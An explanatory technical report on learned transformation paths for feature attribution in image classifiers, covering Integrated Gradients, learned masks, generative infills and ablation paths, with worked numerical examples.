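# Feature attribution by learned transformation paths in image classifiers

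## What a transformation path explains

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "bee". Feature attribution tries to identify which parts of the photograph the label depended on. One family of attribution methods changes the photograph step by step into another image and records how the classifier's output changes. The sequence of images is called a *transformation path*. In the simplest of these methods, the path follows a fixed rule, but in many newer ones an algorithm learns it. A learned path takes more computation than a simple one and may not explain anything more. An algorithm that searches for images that change the classifier's answer may also find a weakness in the classifier instead of showing what the original label depended on.

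### The bee and the blur

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, illustrate the idea with a photograph of a bee from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and a blurred copy. If the classifier labels the sharp picture "bee", we can replace parts of it with the matching parts of the blurred one to see which must be replaced before the label changes. Replacing the striped abdomen alone might change it. Or the classifier may rely on the background, in which case replacing the insect might have little effect.

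A classifier gives every class a number, its *class score*, and chooses the class with the highest score as the label. The raw score is called the *logit*. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Sagemüller and Verdier explain the probability, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, explain the logit, because a probability already close to 1 hardly changes any more. A later example shows that this choice matters more than it seems to.

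The *baseline image* represents missing information. Here it is the blurred copy; a black image and random noise are other common choices. Zhang and colleagues point out that each choice defines absence differently, and Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) note in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* that nobody has an unambiguous definition for photographs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) chose a black image and asked that a baseline have a class score near zero and contain no signal of its own. The second requirement is needed because a tiny, calculated change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image whose score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured against that image would partly reflect the change.

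A *mask* specifies how much of each pixel to replace. It assigns every pixel a value from 0 to 1, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 puts the baseline pixel in its place:

blend = (1 − mask) × input + mask × baseline

A mask with the value 1 over the abdomen and 0 everywhere else produces a sharp photograph with one blurred patch. A mask of 0.5 everywhere produces something like a double exposure. Such in-between values are awkward. A person half-blended into a hallway looks to a human more like a ghost than like half a person, Sagemüller and Verdier remark, and a classifier may likewise put the blend in some quite different class. (Readers who go to the literature should check the convention: Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for instance, write masks the other way round, with 1 for the pixels that stay.)

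### Why one gradient is not enough

Most attribution methods produce an *attribution map*, a heat map that gives each pixel or region a share of the class score. The obvious way to make one is to use the *gradient* of the class score, which requires no path. The gradient has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel's value rises slightly, and calculating it for a neural network takes little compute.

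The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives x no credit, although f depends on nothing else. Similarly, when a classifier's probability for "bee" is almost 1, a small change to any single pixel may not shift it.

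A gradient can also overstate the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad and spends the product of amount, price and exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives shares of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

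*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with both failures by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Write b for the baseline image, x for the input and F for the class score, and let t run from 0 to 1. The images b + t(x − b) form a straight line on which the photograph gradually fades in. The share of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

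To compute a pixel's attribution, one divides the line into equal steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

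Because of the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ), a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input gets a share of exactly zero, however the classifier uses it. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even if it is part of the object being classified. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a blackbird.

### The path integral and completeness

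Nothing in the reasoning so far requires the line to be straight. Let γ(t) be any continuous, piecewise smooth sequence of images with γ(0) = b and γ(1) = x. The share of pixel i is then

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

A pixel's attribution is the gradient for that pixel multiplied by the pixel's change at each moment, summed along the path. On the straight line, each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − bᵢ, and the formula reduces to Integrated Gradients.

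All such integrals satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference in class score between the two ends of the path. By the chain rule, the integrands summed over all pixels equal the rate at which F(γ(t)) changes with t, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives this difference.

On a computer the integral becomes a finite sum, so completeness holds only approximately. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true score difference, and they advise users to check the total each time and add steps if it is off. Zhang and colleagues measured this error for small bird photographs on paths supplied by a generative model. It was 19% of the score difference with 10 steps, about 5% with 50 and just over 1% with 200.

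Before the formula was applied to neural networks, economists developed it to divide the cost of a joint project among the people whose demands caused it. Completeness is their requirement that the shares add up to the total cost. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given path, a short list of axioms and a technical condition rule out any other formula. The choice of path is therefore more open to dispute than the formula.

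### Two pixels

An example with two pixels and the class score f = x₁ × x₂ shows how much room that is. The baseline is (0, 0), where f = 0, and the input is (1, 1), where f = 1, so there is one unit of score to divide between the pixels. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁.

On the straight line, both pixels equal t, so each gradient is also t. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5.

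If x₁ brightens from 0 to 1 before x₂ changes, the gradient for x₁ is 0 throughout because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0. When x₂ then brightens from 0 to 1, x₁ stays at 1, so the gradient for x₂ is 1 throughout and x₂ gets an attribution of 1. Reversing the order swaps the attributions. A curve between these extremes gives a split between them. For example, x₁ = t and x₂ = t² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂.

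The classifier, baseline, input and total are the same in every case, so only the path can account for the different splits. A split can add up to the correct total without being sensible. Lundstrom and colleagues send the path once clockwise around the edge of the square before it follows the diagonal. The shares become 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. Many methods rule out detours of this kind by requiring each pixel's value to move in one direction only, but that condition allows both of the corner routes.

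Averaging over the two orders avoids choosing between them and gives 0.5 each, which agrees with the straight line. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove that this agreement holds for any sum of single-feature terms and products of two features. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it does not hold in general, using the counterexample min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight line assigns the whole change to x₁, which is the smaller value throughout the path, whereas averaging assigns half to each feature. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

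### When all paths agree

All paths between the same two endpoints give the same map if the class score is *additive*, a constant plus a separate term for each pixel: F(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … The gradient for pixel i then depends only on pixel i. Its integral is therefore gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), the difference in that pixel's term between the two endpoints, however the other pixels change along the path.

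Two paths can therefore give different attributions only when pixels interact, meaning that the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another. An image classifier that recognises shapes must have many such interactions, since a single pixel of a bee's wing means little without its neighbours.

Whether attributions depend on the path can depend on whether one explains a classifier's logit or its probability, because one may be additive when the other is not. Take a classifier whose logit is x₁ + x₂ and whose probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(x₁ + x₂)), and move again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For the logit, every path attributes 1 to each pixel. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the straight line attributes 0.19 of that increase to each pixel, while moving x₁ first attributes 0.23 to x₁ and 0.15 to x₂.

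Kavak and Wachinger (2026) explain in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the baseline fixes the total to be explained. Once both endpoints are fixed, changing the path only redistributes that total, so whatever one pixel gains, other pixels lose. If a method introduces both a new baseline and a new path, a better result does not show which change helped.

The redistribution can be large in trained models too. Ward and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees on 600 points with two features, in two clusters along a diagonal, and explained 20 points on that diagonal. The straight line and the average over corner routes both gave the two features about equal credit. After the researchers added 200 training points scattered over the rest of the plane and retrained the classifier, the corner routes gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second,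 while the straight-line split stayed fairly stable. The corner routes leave the diagonal and cross regions with little training data. The classifier's behaviour in those regions really had changed, so the shift does not make the corner-route result wrong, but it does mean that the explanation of a point on the diagonal depended heavily on what the classifier does far away from it.

### Mask paths, integration paths and counterfactual paths

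Researchers have built three rather different tools on the idea of a transformation path.

A *mask path* is a sequence of masks that replaces more and more of the image. It usually starts at the input, with a mask of 0 everywhere, and ends at the baseline, with a mask of 1 everywhere. An algorithm learns the masks, which determine the order in which regions are replaced. In the bee example, the viewer can watch blur spread over the photograph and see which patches stay sharp longest while the classifier still predicts "bee". Sagemüller and Verdier's ablation paths are mask paths.

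Unlike a transformation path, an *integration path* usually runs from baseline to input, and it supplies the images at which gradients are evaluated. The viewer normally sees only the resulting attribution map. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line between the two end images, so its path isn't learned. Other methods use the classifier's gradients to steer the path, or take the path from a generative model. The direction of an integration path is mostly a matter of convention, because reversing it flips the sign of every attribution but doesn't change their relative sizes.

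These two types overlap. As Sagemüller and Verdier observe, the straight line of Integrated Gradients is also a mask path, whose mask has the same value at every pixel and fades from 1 to 0 on the way to the input. Conversely, one can run a smooth mask path backwards and integrate gradients along it. If its masks only grow, the blackbird problem remains, because each pixel stays between its baseline value and its input value. A pixel for which those values are equal never changes, so it gets no credit. A path from an image generator, however, can brighten a black pixel halfway and then darken it again. Kavak and Wachinger note that such a path can therefore give credit to a pixel that is the same at both ends.

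A *counterfactual path* leads from the input to a similar image that the classifier puts in another class, rather than to a baseline that represents missing information. The bee might turn into a plausible fly over a dozen frames. An algorithm has to find both the final image and the path to it. The path shows what would have to be different for the classification to change, which a heat map can't show, but it doesn't divide the class score among the input features. Sarpong and Commey therefore place counterfactual explanations outside additive attribution. Zhang and colleagues use "counterfactual path" differently, for any path from a baseline to the input, which this report calls an integration path.

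## Learning a single mask

The simplest learned explanation is one mask for one photograph. Earlier methods often chose the region to replace by a fixed rule, such as sliding a grey square across the picture and recording how far the class score fell at each position. The square covers only one place at a time, so this method misses regions that matter only together. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used gradient descent to choose the region instead.

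### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi set up the search as one of two games. In the *deletion game*, the algorithm looks for the smallest area that, when replaced, sharply lowers the class score. In the *preservation game*, it looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced.

The two games can give very different results. In the earlier two-pixel classifier x₁ × x₂, with input (1, 1) and a black baseline, blacking out either pixel takes the score from 1 to 0, so the deletion game has to delete only one pixel, while the preservation game has to keep both. With the classifier max(x₁, x₂), either pixel alone keeps the score at 1, so the preservation game has to keep only one pixel, while the deletion game has to delete both.

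In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) applied both the preservation game and the deletion game to a picture of seals. The preservation game kept a small patch showing part of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident. The deletion game needed a much larger region because it had to remove every seal. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, reports that deletion generally needs fewer pixels than preservation. The size of a mask therefore depends on which game produced it and on how redundant the evidence is.

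### The loss

For the deletion game, the algorithm minimises a loss with three terms:

L(m) = F(blend(m)) + λ₁ Σᵢ mᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ |∇mᵢ|^β

The first term is the class score of the blended image, here a probability. Without it, the best mask would replace nothing. The second term penalizes the replaced area, since otherwise the algorithm could blur the whole photograph. The third penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values, which stops the mask from breaking up into specks and fine patterns. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms, and β sets how steeply the third term rises as the differences grow. For the preservation game, the score term changes sign and the area term penalizes kept pixels instead.

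At each step, gradient descent shifts every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers L. By the chain rule, raising mᵢ changes the score at the rate (bᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the gradient evaluated at the current blend. Ignoring smoothness, mᵢ rises if raising it lowers the score at a rate greater than λ₁, and falls otherwise. Integrated Gradients adds up the same product, with the opposite sign, along its straight line, so the blackbird problem returns when the baseline is black.

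Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 such steps per photograph on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with blur as the replacement. In one picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the "chocolate sauce" pictures in ImageNet seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

Dabkowski and Gal combine the games. Their mask must keep enough for the classifier to recognise the object, and the inverted mask, which replaces exactly the kept region, must leave too little:

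L(m) = −log F(blend(m)) + λ₃ F(blend(1 − m))^0.3 + λ₁ × (share kept) + λ₂ × (roughness)

The exponent of 0.3 keeps the second term sensitive to that probability even when the probability is already small. In the seal example, a mask that kept only one face would now score badly, because the inverted mask would leave the other seals visible.

### Adversarial masks

An *adversarial mask* changes a classifier's decision by exploiting a weakness in the classifier, without removing the evidence it used. Dabkowski and Gal show one for a photograph that a classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat". The mask makes a change that a person can hardly see, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole.

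The deletion game seems especially prone to this. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, and anything that raises the probability of one of the other 999 can lower that of the original class. Preservation has to support one particular class, which is harder to do by accident. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, suspect that this difference is why they saw more artefacts in deletion maps than in preservation maps.

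Most defences make fine patterns impossible or unreliable. Besides the roughness penalty, Fong and Vedaldi learned a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, enlarged it to the size of the photograph and shifted it by a few random pixels at each step. To check the results, they blurred the finished masks further, converted them to black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 images using blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probability still fell quickly with all three. A mask that relied on a delicate pattern should have failed this test. The test is weaker against coarser artefacts, such as a patch whose outline resembles some other object.

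Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something real about a network, but exclude them because they want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions. The smoothness terms therefore encode a judgement about which changes count as normal, and the learned mask depends on that judgement as well as on the classifier.

### Fixing the area in advance

A class score, an area and a roughness have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and the loss gives no basis for choosing among them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) therefore fixes the area beforehand. The user chooses an area, say 5% of the photograph, and the algorithm searches for the smooth mask that keeps that much and gives the highest class score.

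To enforce the area, the algorithm sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list of zeros for the share to keep, followed by ones for the rest. It penalises the squared difference so heavily that the area acts as a hard limit. Smoothness needs no weight either, because the algorithm builds every mask from overlapping soft-edged discs.

The researchers tried six mask areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and chose the smallest at which the masked photograph's logit reached that of the original. They call the result an *extremal perturbation* because no smaller mask of the same kind does as well. This holds only if the search found the best mask at each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Even then, a slightly smaller mask might do as well, because they tested only six sizes.

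For one photograph of a porcupine, the best region covering 15% of the image scored higher than the whole picture. The surroundings may have counted against "porcupine", or the search may have tuned the region to score higher than any normal picture would, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Below the extremal area, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, which Fong and colleagues take as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily.

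### What fills the replaced area

All these losses assume that replacing a region removes its information. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested this by replacing the birds in 1,000 photographs. A classifier that had labelled 92.3% of the originals correctly was still right for 26.4% of them when the birds were blurred, 13.3% when they were filled with grey, 8.9% when they were replaced with generated background and 4.4% when they were replaced with noise. Blurring leaves much of the information in place, and even blurring the entire picture left an average probability of 0.32 for the original class across 2,000 photographs.

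A fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may look like grass and raise the score for "giraffe". When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out random segments of photographs, the classifier put about a fifth of the altered photographs into three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

Chang and colleagues use a *generative infill*, in which an image-generating network paints plausible content into the hole from what surrounds it. Missing information then means "whatever might plausibly have been there", and the ideal class score is an average over the possibilities. Their method, FIDO, learns for each pixel a probability of being replaced. At each step it

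1. draws a batch of all-or-nothing masks from these probabilities,
2. fills the holes with generated content,
3. runs the classifier on the results, and
4. adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, using a continuous approximation because an all-or-nothing choice has no gradient.

The final probabilities are the attribution map. One photograph takes about a minute on a single graphics card.

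Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the masked region. The strongest generator produced maps with the smallest share outside the human-drawn box around the object. Its maps also required removing the fewest pixels to lower the classifier's score. This second test favours that generator because the same generator filled the removed pixels, but maps from two other context-based fills also beat those from blur and noise.

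A realistic fill can also restore the evidence it was meant to remove. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the generator completed a partly covered freight car, and the score fell less than it did with a grey patch. A region that can be predicted well from its surroundings will therefore receive little attribution, even if the classifier relies on it. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generative fills constrain the explanation too strongly, and proposes replacing them with knockoffs, which are statistical stand-ins for the original pixels.

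The two groups disagree about whether the preservation or deletion game is better suited to a generator. Chang and colleagues prefer preservation because they saw fewer artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the same generator, given only a bird, pasted feathers and beaks into the background, because it had not been trained to fill in a background from the object alone. Their deletion-based method had a lower localisation error than FIDO (24.0% against 27.9%), but it also differs from FIDO in having no area or smoothness weights and in adding pixels to the mask greedily. With plain blur instead of the generator, its error was 24.4%, so the generator contributed little to that result. The generator contributed more on their other measures, including the deletion score, which tracks the class score as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

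### Networks that output masks

Searching for each mask separately is slow. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to minimise their loss. It takes a photograph and a class, returns a mask in one pass and handles more than a hundred pictures a second. In medical imaging, Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, trained a mask network together with a generator that replaces diseased tissue with healthy tissue. The mask network produced 75 mammogram maps a second, while a per-image search with the same fill took 27 seconds for one map, about 2,000 times as long. These speeds exclude training time, and training has to be repeated for each new classifier.

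A network also fails differently from a search on one photograph. The search can adapt to that photograph's quirks, whereas the network has to learn a method that works across thousands of pictures. Dabkowski and Gal argue that this makes adversarial masks harder to learn, though not impossible. But a network can learn its own shortcuts. Theirs at first ignored the requested class and always marked the dominant object, so they requested a wrong class in 30% of training cases and rewarded the network for selecting nothing.

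Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network called the Explainer, which returns masks for all classes at once. Its loss rewards masks for which the classifier gives the right labels on the kept regions and spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes on the rest. The loss also includes a smoothness term and an area term that lets each object's mask vary freely in size between a minimum and a maximum.

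The masks were fairly specific to their class. On pictures with cats, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73% without a mask, 61% when it saw only the region marked for "cat", and 6% when it saw only the region marked for "dog". Stalder and colleagues also trained their architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. With that loss, the classifier gave "cat" 73% when it saw the "cat" region, but still 59% when it saw the "dog" region, so those masks left far too much of the image visible.

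Stalder and colleagues train on the true labels rather than the classifier's own predictions. They justify this by the classifier's high accuracy on the training pictures, but there is still a risk that the Explainer learns to outline cats in general instead of finding what the classifier used in a given picture. Some results suggest this did not happen. Masks for "train", for example, included the tracks, which appear in most training pictures of trains. In other cases a mask spilled onto the bars below a horse or the water around a boat, and it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the Explainer is responsible. Training also did not always work well. For one classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the masks agreed with human outlines on 65% of pixels, while an empty mask would have agreed on 70%.

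### Contours and learned budgets

Newer per-image methods try to remove the need for tuning. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid of mask values with a closed curve. The algorithm learns the curve's centre, its average radius and a few waves that push the edge in or out at different angles. A curve with K waves has 2K + 3 parameters. That is 13 in the main experiments, compared with 784 for a 28 × 28 mask, so the curve is too simple to form a fine adversarial pattern.

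The loss combines both games, but it compares the network's internal representations of the altered and original pictures rather than their class scores. The resulting map therefore shows what the network encodes about the picture, which may include more than is needed to predict the label. On 100 ImageNet pictures and a network trained without labels, 81% of the map's weight fell inside the human-drawn region, compared with 76% for extremal perturbations. On a conventionally trained network, the figure was 78%, compared with 81% for extremal perturbations.

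These figures measure agreement with people. The evidence for faithfulness, or how well the map reflects what the network uses, is weaker. For the network trained without labels, the paper reports a faithfulness correlation of 0.045 in its main results and −0.033 in its appendix, with a 95% interval from −0.118 to 0.051, which is compatible with no relation. The method takes about 8.6 seconds per picture, against 6.1 for extremal perturbations on the same hardware, and it works poorly on long, hollow or strongly curved objects.

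*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, which takes nearly the opposite approach and learns a value for every pixel. It plays the preservation game with a learned budget. The algorithm scales the amounts kept so that their average equals the budget, then caps each at 1. Keeping more of one pixel means keeping less of others, so most pixels end up almost fully kept or almost fully replaced. The loss is the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for the altered and original pictures, plus a penalty on the budget, with no roughness term. The fill mixes blur with a distorted copy of the same photograph, redrawn at every step. The algorithm also randomly crops, turns and recolours the altered picture so that fragile patterns would not survive.

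In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their neighbours. A standard classifier, ViT-B/16, then gave the original class an average probability of 74% with SEAMS, 56% with the best competing method and 24% with extremal perturbations. SEAMS did less well when the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels first, coming fourth of ten methods on that classifier. This is expected from the preservation game. In an image of a basket of strawberries, for example, SEAMS may keep one or a few, and removing those leaves plenty of others.

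The researchers tested the masks on a second classifier with a different architecture to see whether they merely exploited the first. The masks gave an average probability of 59% on the classifier they were learned on and 54% on the second, which suggests that most of the kept evidence is real. The margin over randomly scattered pixels is modest, though. Those reached 44% on the second classifier, helped by a fill that interpolates between them.

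The choice of fill still matters a great deal. Over ten pictures, the kept pixels gave an average class probability of 0.93 on a blurred background and 0.68 on grey. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 1.00 and 0.26, so the kept pixels were enough only together with the blurred remains of the rest of the picture.

### Oversized masks and missing ranks

Masks can be larger than necessary for several reasons. If blur leaves the class recognisable, the deletion game may enlarge the mask until it covers the whole picture. If the user fixes the kept area at 40% when 5% would do, the algorithm has to keep another 35% of the picture unnecessarily. Protection against adversarial masks can also enlarge them, because a smooth mask can't cover a thin leg or a whisker without covering some of its surroundings. Dabkowski and Gal found that the strong smoothness penalty needed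 in per-image searches made the masks blurry and imprecise. Weakening the penalty brings back the adversarial patterns.

Even a mask of the right size doesn't rank the regions inside it. A nearly binary mask gives the whiskers and the ear the same value, although the classifier may need one far more than the other. A value of 0.5 means that a pixel is half replaced, not that it is half as important, so intermediate values don't provide a ranking either. More computation can even leave less information about the order of importance. When Trędowicz and colleagues cut SEAMS from 500 steps to 50, the time per picture fell from 49 seconds to 5, and the average probability with 10% of pixels kept rose from 73% to 80%. Longer runs made the masks sparser, so they ranked fewer pixels.

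Fong and colleagues had the same problem in a test that required each method to pick its single most important point. A binary mask weights all the points it keeps equally, so they added up masks for four different areas and smoothed the sum. But their algorithm learns each mask separately, so the best 5% need not lie inside the best 10%. The smaller mask might keep one seal's whiskers while the larger mask keeps a different seal's head. To get an order in which the evidence disappears, an algorithm has to learn the masks together, so that each region stays replaced after it is first replaced.

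## Learning a whole path of masks

Sagemüller and Verdier learn the masks together, in what they call an *ablation path*. Their algorithm takes a photograph, a baseline image and a class, and searches for the best sequence of masks leading from the photograph to the baseline. They first described it in 2022 and published the peer-reviewed version in 2023.

### The conditions on a path

Write φₜ for the mask at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. A sequence of masks counts as an ablation path if it meets three conditions:

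1. φ₀ is 0 at every pixel, and φ₁ is 1 at every pixel.
2. No pixel's mask value falls as t rises.
3. The average of φₜ over all pixels is t.

The first condition makes every path run from the photograph to the baseline. Without it, a path could stop after replacing some unimportant background, and we couldn't fairly compare its average class score with that of a complete path.

The second condition requires replaced pixels to stay replaced, so the masks define an order over the pixels. Without this condition, the algorithm could optimize the mask separately at each point on the path, as extremal perturbations do for each mask area.

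The third condition makes the path replace area at constant speed, so the mask at t = 0.3 replaces 30% of the image. Without this condition, the algorithm could leave the photograph untouched until near the end of the path and then jump to the baseline. The class score would stay high for most of the path, but a viewer would learn nothing about which regions produced it. Constant speed also removes the need for an area penalty and its weight λ₁.

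The second and third conditions together rule out jumps. Between times s and t, the mask values rise by exactly t − s on average, so a path with 20 equal steps replaces another 5% of the image at each step. All three conditions are linear, so the average of two ablation paths is also an ablation path. The best path can still be hard to find, because the class score is not a linear function of the mask. A gradient search may stop at a path that no small change improves, even though a very different path would score higher.

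### Retaining and dissipating scores

Many paths meet these conditions, so the algorithm needs a score to choose among them. The *retaining score* is the average class score along the path, with the class score given as a probability:

R(φ) = ∫₀¹ F(blend(φₜ)) dt

R(φ) is high if the classifier keeps predicting "bee" while most of the photograph disappears. The *dissipating score* is 1 − R(φ), which is high if the probability of "bee" drops sharply early on. The two scores correspond to the preservation and deletion games, applied to all mask areas at once.

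Take a picture with four regions of equal size: a bee's abdomen (A), its wings (B), a flower (C) and the sky (D). Suppose that the classifier gives "bee" these probabilities:

| Visible regions | Probability of "bee" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A but not B | 0.6 |
| B but not A | 0.2 |
| neither A nor B | 0.1 |

The flower and the sky make no difference. A path that removes one region at a time has four stages before the picture is gone, counting the complete picture as the first.

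Removing D, C, B and then A gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The retaining score is their average, 0.825, and no other order does better. Removing A, B, C and then D gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. These average 0.325, so the dissipating score is 0.675, which is also the best possible. Random orders have an average retaining score of about 0.56.

Swapping C and D changes neither score. The path has to remove one before the other, but their order is arbitrary. A viewer who sees only the masks might still think the flower matters more than the sky. To avoid this mistake, the viewer has to check the probability beside each mask, which here stays at 0.9 while both regions disappear.

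### Contrastive and boundary-straddling scores

In the bee example, the best dissipating order is the best retaining order in reverse, but this isn't always so. Suppose instead that A and B each show a seal, and that the classifier gives "seal" a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Removing the regions in the order B, C, D, A or C, D, B, A keeps the probability at 0.9 until A is removed. Both orders therefore have a retaining score of 0.9, although the first removes a seal before the background.

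The *contrastive score* combines the retaining score of a path with the dissipating score of the opposite path, which removes the same regions in reverse. At time t, the opposite path uses the mask 1 − φ₁₋ₜ. If we add the two scores, the order B, C, D, A gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, because its reverse leaves a seal visible until the end. The order C, D, B, A gets 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, because its reverse removes both seals first. The contrastive score is therefore higher for the order that treats both seals as evidence. This is also why Dabkowski and Gal combined the two games for a single mask.

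The *boundary-straddling score* applies to a pair of paths. One path should have a high retaining score and the other a high dissipating score, and the two should stay as close together as possible on opposite sides of the *decision boundary*, where the classifier's label changes.

In the bee example, suppose the label changes at a probability of 0.5. With half the picture replaced, the best retaining path shows A and B, and the best dissipating path shows C and D. These two images have nothing in common, so comparing them doesn't isolate much. If the algorithm pulls the paths together, the first might show A and C (0.6) and the second B and C (0.2). The images now differ only in whether they show the abdomen or the wings.

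In any pair of images that straddles the decision boundary, the one labelled "bee" contains the abdomen and the other doesn't. The wings raise the probability of "bee" by 0.3 when the abdomen is visible, but they never change the label. Such a pair may therefore explain the label well but miss part of what produces the class score.

### The cost of never restoring a pixel

A single ranking of pixels can be a compromise between the best sets of different sizes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give a condition that avoids this compromise, which is that for every n, the best set of n pixels lies inside the best set of n + 1 pixels. When this condition holds, the ranking with the highest average score contains the best set of every size.

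Møller and colleagues point out that additive attribution assumes a stricter condition than theirs. The regions in the bee example interact, since the abdomen adds 0.7 to the probability when the wings are visible but only 0.5 when they aren't. The example still meets the weaker condition because the best single region is A, the best pair is A and B, and adding either remaining region to that pair gives a best set of three.

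A small change breaks the condition. Suppose B and C together give 0.9, A gives 0.6 whenever B and C are not both visible, and everything else gives 0.1. The best single region is still A, but the best pair is now B and C. Choosing the best set separately at each size would average 0.825. No path can achieve this, because it would have to remove A to show B and C alone and then bring A back. The best path keeps A until last and averages 0.75. It never shows B and C without A, so a viewer would not learn from it that B and C are sufficient on their own.

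Such cases are likely in photographs with redundant evidence. A viewer who needs the smallest sufficient region at one area may then do better with a separate mask for that area, since a path gives a consistent order but a somewhat worse mask at some areas.

### The algorithm

The search can begin with the uniform fade of Integrated Gradients, in which every pixel has the mask value t at time t. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

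1. It blends the photograph and the baseline with each mask on the path, runs the classifier on every blend, and moves the mask values in the direction that improves the score.
2. It smooths each mask, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values.
3. It projects the result back to a valid path.
4. It pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.
5. If it is learning a boundary-straddling pair, it pinches the two paths together around the decision boundary.

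For the retaining score, the algorithm calculates the gradient at each time as it does for a single mask. But because the average mask value at time t must remain t, only differences between the pixels' gradients matter. If replacing a little more sky lowers the probability less than replacing a little more abdomen does, the sky's mask value rises and the abdomen's falls.

A gradient step usually breaks the conditions. Some values leave the range from 0 to 1, some replaced pixels start to return, and the replaced area no longer matches t. The projection brings the values back into range and stops any pixel's value from falling over time. The replaced area then goes from 0 to 1 without ever falling, so it equals each t at some point on the path, and the algorithm can re-time the path so that this happens at time t.

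Pushing mask values towards 0 or 1 removes the half-blends described earlier. Without this push, a path could stay close to a uniform fade, in which no region is clearly present or absent. Smoothing partly counteracts the push by softening the edges it sharpens. Together, they favour broad regions with fairly narrow edges.

The masks still need to be soft during the search. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) learn a similar nested sequence of five masks, average the masks into a heat map and compute the map's insertion score as an average probability. When they required all-or-nothing masks during the search and approximated the gradient, the score fell from 0.512 to 0.128.

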